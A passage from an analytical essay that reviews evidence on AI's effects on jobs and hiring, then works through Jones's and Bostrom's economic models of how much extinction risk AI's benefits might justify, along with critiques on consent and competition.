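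The findings of no effect rule out a collapse such as a relative fall of 20 per cent across all workers in exposed occupations, which would lie far outside the interval. They do not rule out a loss of a few per cent, and the survey includes too few people aged 22 to 25 for precise estimates of that group. The Budget Lab and the Canaries study can therefore both be right.

### Unemployment and layoffs blamed on AI

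US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That rate is far below the 10 to 20 per cent that Amodei thought possible by 2030, but it does not reflect openings that disappear when the people who might have filled them take other work.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees was initially 5 percentage points lower and their earnings were 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that unemployment among recent graduates as a whole did not jump in the summer of 2026, even when it counted people who wanted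 a job but had stopped looking. The results are compatible because the first study covers a smaller group and includes people who settled for worse jobs.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies themselves blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. It also reports 319,000 extra construction jobs from building data centres. These jobs don't cancel out the layoffs, because a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, covering the same Goldman report, notes that the construction jobs may also disappear when the buildings are finished.

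Companies' explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of what AI has done, because they can overstate or understate its effect. A firm with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because it is adopting AI. Another may cut staff to pay for data centres, in which case spending on AI caused the layoffs but AI did not take over the work. A firm that has replaced people with AI may keep quiet to avoid public anger. The count also includes only announced cuts, so it misses the main change in the payroll records, which is that employers hired fewer young people.

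Companies can also become more or less inclined to blame AI for layoffs, so a fall in the number that do does not prove that AI's effect has faded. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that companies blamed AI for about 1,200 layoffs in October 2026, well below the monthly average. CFi.CN adds that they now more often cite market and economic conditions. Yet Goldman's analyst described AI's effect on the labour market as increasingly visible in recent months, pointing to weak employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology.

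Young people may have the most trouble getting into exposed occupations, but older workers may suffer more than the payroll study suggests when they are forced out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are harmed most, taking about five weeks longer to find a new job.

### Data that would settle the question

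Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would cover every job in the country, be updated often, and record each worker's age and occupation. That would show whether young people missing from the payrolls of ADP's clients have found similar work at firms outside the sample. To tell whether AI was responsible, economists would also need to know how much each employer used AI before it decided whom to hire, and whether the employer hired replacements for people who left.

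*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) uses a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. It finds that the advertised work became less exposed to AI after the middle of 2023. About half of that change came from employers advertising different jobs, and nearly 40 per cent from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Exposure scores therefore need to be based on current information about what jobs involve, because a score from 2023 may describe a junior analyst's job that no longer exists in that form.

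The rival explanations predict different patterns in such records. If AI is displacing young workers, hiring should fall earliest and most at employers that automate junior tasks, and it should stay low when the wider job market recovers. If the cause is a general hiring slump, the gap should close in a recovery, both at heavy users of AI and at other firms. If AI affects hiring through customers and expectations, hiring should fall across a whole industry, including at firms that have not adopted AI, and only comparisons between industries or regions would reveal the effect.

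Denmark already has most of the necessary records. A new round of the Danish survey, covering agents as well as chatbots and linked to hiring data through the end of 2026, would test whether the finding of no effect still holds after two years of better AI. The survey would be most useful before the next recession, because a downturn would open a gap between young and older workers regardless of AI's effects.

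## How much risk the benefits could justify

The chance of catastrophe that AI's benefits could justify depends partly on what people value, so better evidence about jobs and AI agents would not settle it. The security practitioners' limits ranged from below 1 per cent to 20 per cent or more. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work drew attention to the dangers of superintelligence, have each tried to calculate a limit, and both answers depend heavily on how much AI would lengthen human life.

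### Trading a risk of extinction for income

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones imagines a society that must decide how long to use advanced AI. In each year of use, everyone's consumption (what they spend on living) grows at a rate *g*, and there is a probability *d* of human extinction.

To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. American policymakers value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as *d* times that value is less than *g*, so society should stop when:

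value of a year of life = *g* ÷ *d*

In Jones's model, if AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. A year of life is initially worth 6 times a person's annual consumption, and society should use AI until that multiple reaches 10. The multiple rises because richer people gain less from each extra dollar but have more to lose by dying. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is only 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how sharply the answer can change.

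How long the value of a year of life takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists call relative risk aversion. When this is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises with the natural logarithm of income, so a rise of 4 requires income to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth. The chance of surviving all 40 is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67 per cent, so this society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

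With a relative risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57, and income takes only four and a half years to reach that level.

| Relative risk aversion | Income when society stops | Years of AI use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
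| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The first row assumes logarithmic utility, which implies that an infinite income would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones reasonably finds this unappealing. Many economists use risk-aversion values above 1, which make society far more cautious.

### Why longer lives change the answer

With a relative risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula for a person's wellbeing in a year is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even limitless wealth would raise it by only a sixth. People would get part of that gain without AI, because incomes already grow by about 2 per cent a year.

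A second model in the same paper replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or AI brings faster growth from then on. Jones also considers what happens if AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Relative risk aversion of 2 | Relative risk aversion of 3 |
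|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Limitless income | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Limitless income and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Longer lives matter so much because they are "in the same units" as the risk. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, whereas extra income brings less and less wellbeing as people get richer. Jones discounts later years by 1 per cent a year, so doubling life expectancy less than doubles the value of a life in the model. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year raises that value from 50 discounted years, or 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), to about 67, or 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005). That gain alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction.

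With a relative risk aversion of 2, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, the bottom of Hubinger's estimate, should therefore reject AI if it only makes people richer but accept it if it doubles life expectancy. But Jones assumes the medical gain and does not estimate how likely it is. If 10 per cent growth came with a 50 per cent chance of halving the death rate, the acceptable risk would fall from 29 to about 19 per cent.

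The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. Jones points out that society might do better to wait until further safety work can no longer reduce the risk, and then make this calculation.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks what society should pay to make it less dangerous. At the same value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could reasonably spend 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year to remove it entirely.

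Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, so a 1 per cent risk from AI might seem to justify giving up at least as much. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4 per cent was the ideal amount. People also knew that staying at home reduced infections, whereas it is much less clear how far spending on safety research would reduce the risk from AI.

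To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the share of it that money can remove and the effectiveness of spending. In 65 per cent of them, the best choice was to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, and the average was 8.1 per cent. In 33 per cent, the best choice was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The simulations don't count the welfare of future generations.

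The spending figures in Jones's model look too high by his own arithmetic, at least in the March 2025 draft. In the central case, society spends 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years and cuts the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.67 per cent. That would cost about $134,000 per person, but at $10 million a life, a cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000. The model appears to measure the value of life in single years of consumption while treating ten years of spending as one unit, which makes spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is.

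However, the case for spending 1 per cent of GDP on safety work does not depend on the model. It would cost about $8,500 per person over ten years, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to 0.915 per cent. It is uncertain whether this work can achieve that, but the reduction is modest for people who believe the risk is 10 per cent or more.

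### Bostrom's case for moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die if nothing changes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die of it without an operation. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient would gain many more years in better health.

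In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence either kills everyone or keeps their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability of catastrophe, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, the same calculation would give a limit of 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

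Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Waiting is often better than either, because safety work can reduce the risk in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and each year of work removes a tenth of whatever remains. The first year removes 5 percentage points, while about 2.5 per cent of people die before the launch. Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year removes only 1 point, but people are still dying at the same rate. Bostrom's formula gives these results for a starting risk of 50 per cent:

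| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The wait is longest at middling rates of progress. Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary.

Bostrom advises moving fast and then pausing because he also assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then examine the system directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, instead of guessing what it will be like. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress and then perhaps a year of fast progress, followed by diminishing returns. A month's delay at that stage would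 therefore improve safety more than a month's delay now. He often finds a pause of a few months to a few years best, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gave a similar reason for slowing down now rather than in 2023.

The best length for a pause also depends on what researchers find. In another version of the model, they test the system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. The testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

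The timing would be hard to get right. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, suggests in his newsletter that critics might compare such a late pause to catching a falling knife (Clark, in *Import AI 445*), where you get hurt if you grab too early and miss if you grab too late. Bostrom accepts that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving development into secrecy or becoming permanent, and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

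### Future people, long lives and other medicine

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, so in his calculation human extinction is bad because about eight billion people die early, and the loss of all later generations adds nothing. Even modest concern for those generations lowers the break-even risk. If each person values the survival of humanity as much as 1,000 extra years of their own life, and humanity would survive without superintelligence, the comparison becomes (1 − *x*) × 2,400 against 1,040, and the break-even risk falls from 97 to 57 per cent. If they value it as much as 10,000 extra years, the break-even risk falls to 12 per cent.

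Bostrom replies that he set out to examine one moral perspective at a time and left the interests of possible future people for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls this a deniability clause. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first when the decision may be close. Bostrom's reply is a sound defence of the calculation, but it also means that nobody should quote the 97 per cent as the risk humanity ought to accept.

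Caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk as well as lower it. In his paper on the AI dilemma, Jones considers a case in which society discounts the future much less. For an AI that brings limitless income but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent (with a relative risk aversion of 2). If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because all later generations would live longer too. But Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He notes that many people think the first is worse, and on their view the acceptable risks should be lower.

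A lifespan of 1,400 years is also a very large gain to assume. Bostrom considers it conservative, because it assumes that people would still die of accidents and infectious disease as often as healthy young people do now. The gain shrinks if people value distant years less than near ones. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 40 remaining years are worth about 18 discounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33. The break-even risk in the simplest model then drops from 97 to 44 per cent, and even immortality would raise it only to 45 per cent.

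The simplest model also assumes that people have no other way to live longer. If specialised tools such as AlphaFold, or ordinary medical research, could deliver much of the gain, people would have less reason to accept the risk of superintelligence. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under Bostrom's timing formula is about 9 years, which leaves a risk of 19 per cent at launch. If other medicine cut the present death rate by 90 per cent, the best wait would be about 32 years, and the risk at launch would be below 2 per cent.

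Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing, or even the firm prospect of one, could justify a much longer delay, because people could then expect to survive the wait. He thinks near-AGI systems are unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Such a treatment also lengthens the pause less in his fuller models, where most safety progress comes soon after developers build the system. But he models the effects of this breakthrough without estimating how likely it is, and the case for hurrying depends on that probability.

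### When some people lose

Jones's models follow an average person, so they cannot represent an economy in which AI makes some people rich and takes away other people's jobs. His formula for wellbeing shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI causes a one-time rise of 35 per cent in average income, there is no other growth, and relative risk aversion is 2.

| Who gets the gain | Average wellbeing (6 today) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
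|---|---|---|
| Everyone's income rises by 35% | 6.26 | 4.1% |
| Half of people double their income and half lose 30% | 6.04 | 0.6% |

The economy grows by the same amount in both rows, but the acceptable risk is about a seventh as large in the second, because lost income hurts displaced workers a lot while the winners get less wellbeing from each extra dollar. The displaced workers should accept no risk, since they are worse off even if everything goes well. Measures to protect workers, such as wage insurance, capital accounts or a basic income, could move the economy towards the first row and so increase the risk worth taking.

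Jones and Bostrom expect poor people to be more willing to accept risk. In Jones's formula, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone with half the average American income and 13 years to someone with twice the average. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the richer person would reject advanced AI from the start, while the poorer one would accept it for about 11 years. Bostrom adds that people who are old or ill have less time to wait, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch.

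That argument holds only if the worst off share in the gains. In Bostrom's models, everyone gets the longer life, and he leaves aside whether the citizens of leading countries or the owners of AI companies would benefit more. If only one person in ten received the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years. A risk of up to 77 per cent would still be acceptable under the formula, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without any prospect of living longer.

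### Harms short of extinction

Most of the security problems that practitioners ranked highest, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, could do enormous damage without killing everyone. Jones's models include only extinction or success, so lesser disasters do not count against AI. Suppose developing AI also brings a 20 per cent chance of a war or social collapse that permanently reduces the survivors' wellbeing by a tenth, an expected loss of 2 per cent. The extinction risk that 10 per cent growth could justify would then fall from 4.9 per cent to about 3 per cent. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would fall only from 29 to about 28 per cent.

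Lesser harms therefore matter most if the benefits are mainly economic. They would matter more if they reduced wellbeing by more than a tenth, as a permanent dictatorship that used obedient AI to control its citizens could. In Bostrom's case of 20 extra years, a life half as good as today's would make the gamble a bad one even with no risk of extinction, because 60 years at half quality are worth only 30 at today's quality, fewer than the 40 expected without the gamble.

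He does consider dangers that might arise shortly before superintelligence, including new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and war between major powers. These would increase the death rate while people waited, so the best pause in his model becomes shorter. That makes sense if the dangerous systems already exist and superintelligence would protect people from them. But a government that has not yet built those systems could avoid the danger by not building them, and the same harms would then be a reason to slow down earlier.

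### Who may accept the risk for others

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that a company that releases a potentially catastrophic AI system puts billions of people at risk without asking them. He contrasts this with a taxi driver who at least asks the passengers whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Bostrom's patient also chooses whether to have the operation, whereas the launch of superintelligence would affect the whole world at once.

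Medicine requires each patient's informed consent, but Häggström accepts that this rule does not work for a technology that affects everyone. One refusal would stop any large project if each person had a veto, while majority rule would expose some people to a risk they had not agreed to. He therefore argues for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He thinks this would be necessary even if the technology were sure to work, because it would upend the labour market and most of the rest of society. In his reply to Bostrom, he calls for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

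Requiring consent could change the answer even if everyone agreed on the facts. The gamble in which one person in ten gets 1,400 years of life is worth taking on average, but the other nine would vote against it. Häggström expects most people to reject even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, though this is a guess and not a survey result. People who are old or seriously ill might answer differently.

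A majority that votes to wait also imposes a risk on others. Someone with a fatal disease might accept the gamble and would die because other people refused it. Bostrom's analogy is strongest in this case. Many people still see a moral difference between failing to save someone and exposing them to a new danger, and on that view whoever wants to launch must justify it.

Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on how many times it will be taken. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that continued AI development causes extinction, partly because AI might protect humanity from other threats. Häggström, following Aaronson, calls such a limit a Faust parameter and warns against applying it to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 per cent, so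 companies that each stayed within the limit could together make extinction more likely than not.

Competing companies have little reason to keep to a shared limit. In the 2025 paper, Jones notes that their decisions can do huge harm to others, so without intervention they will almost certainly take the wrong amount of risk. A company's owners collect the profits if a model succeeds but bear only a tiny part of the loss if it kills everyone. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would make developers pay for some of the danger they create, but it would not give the people in danger a say in whether to accept the risk.
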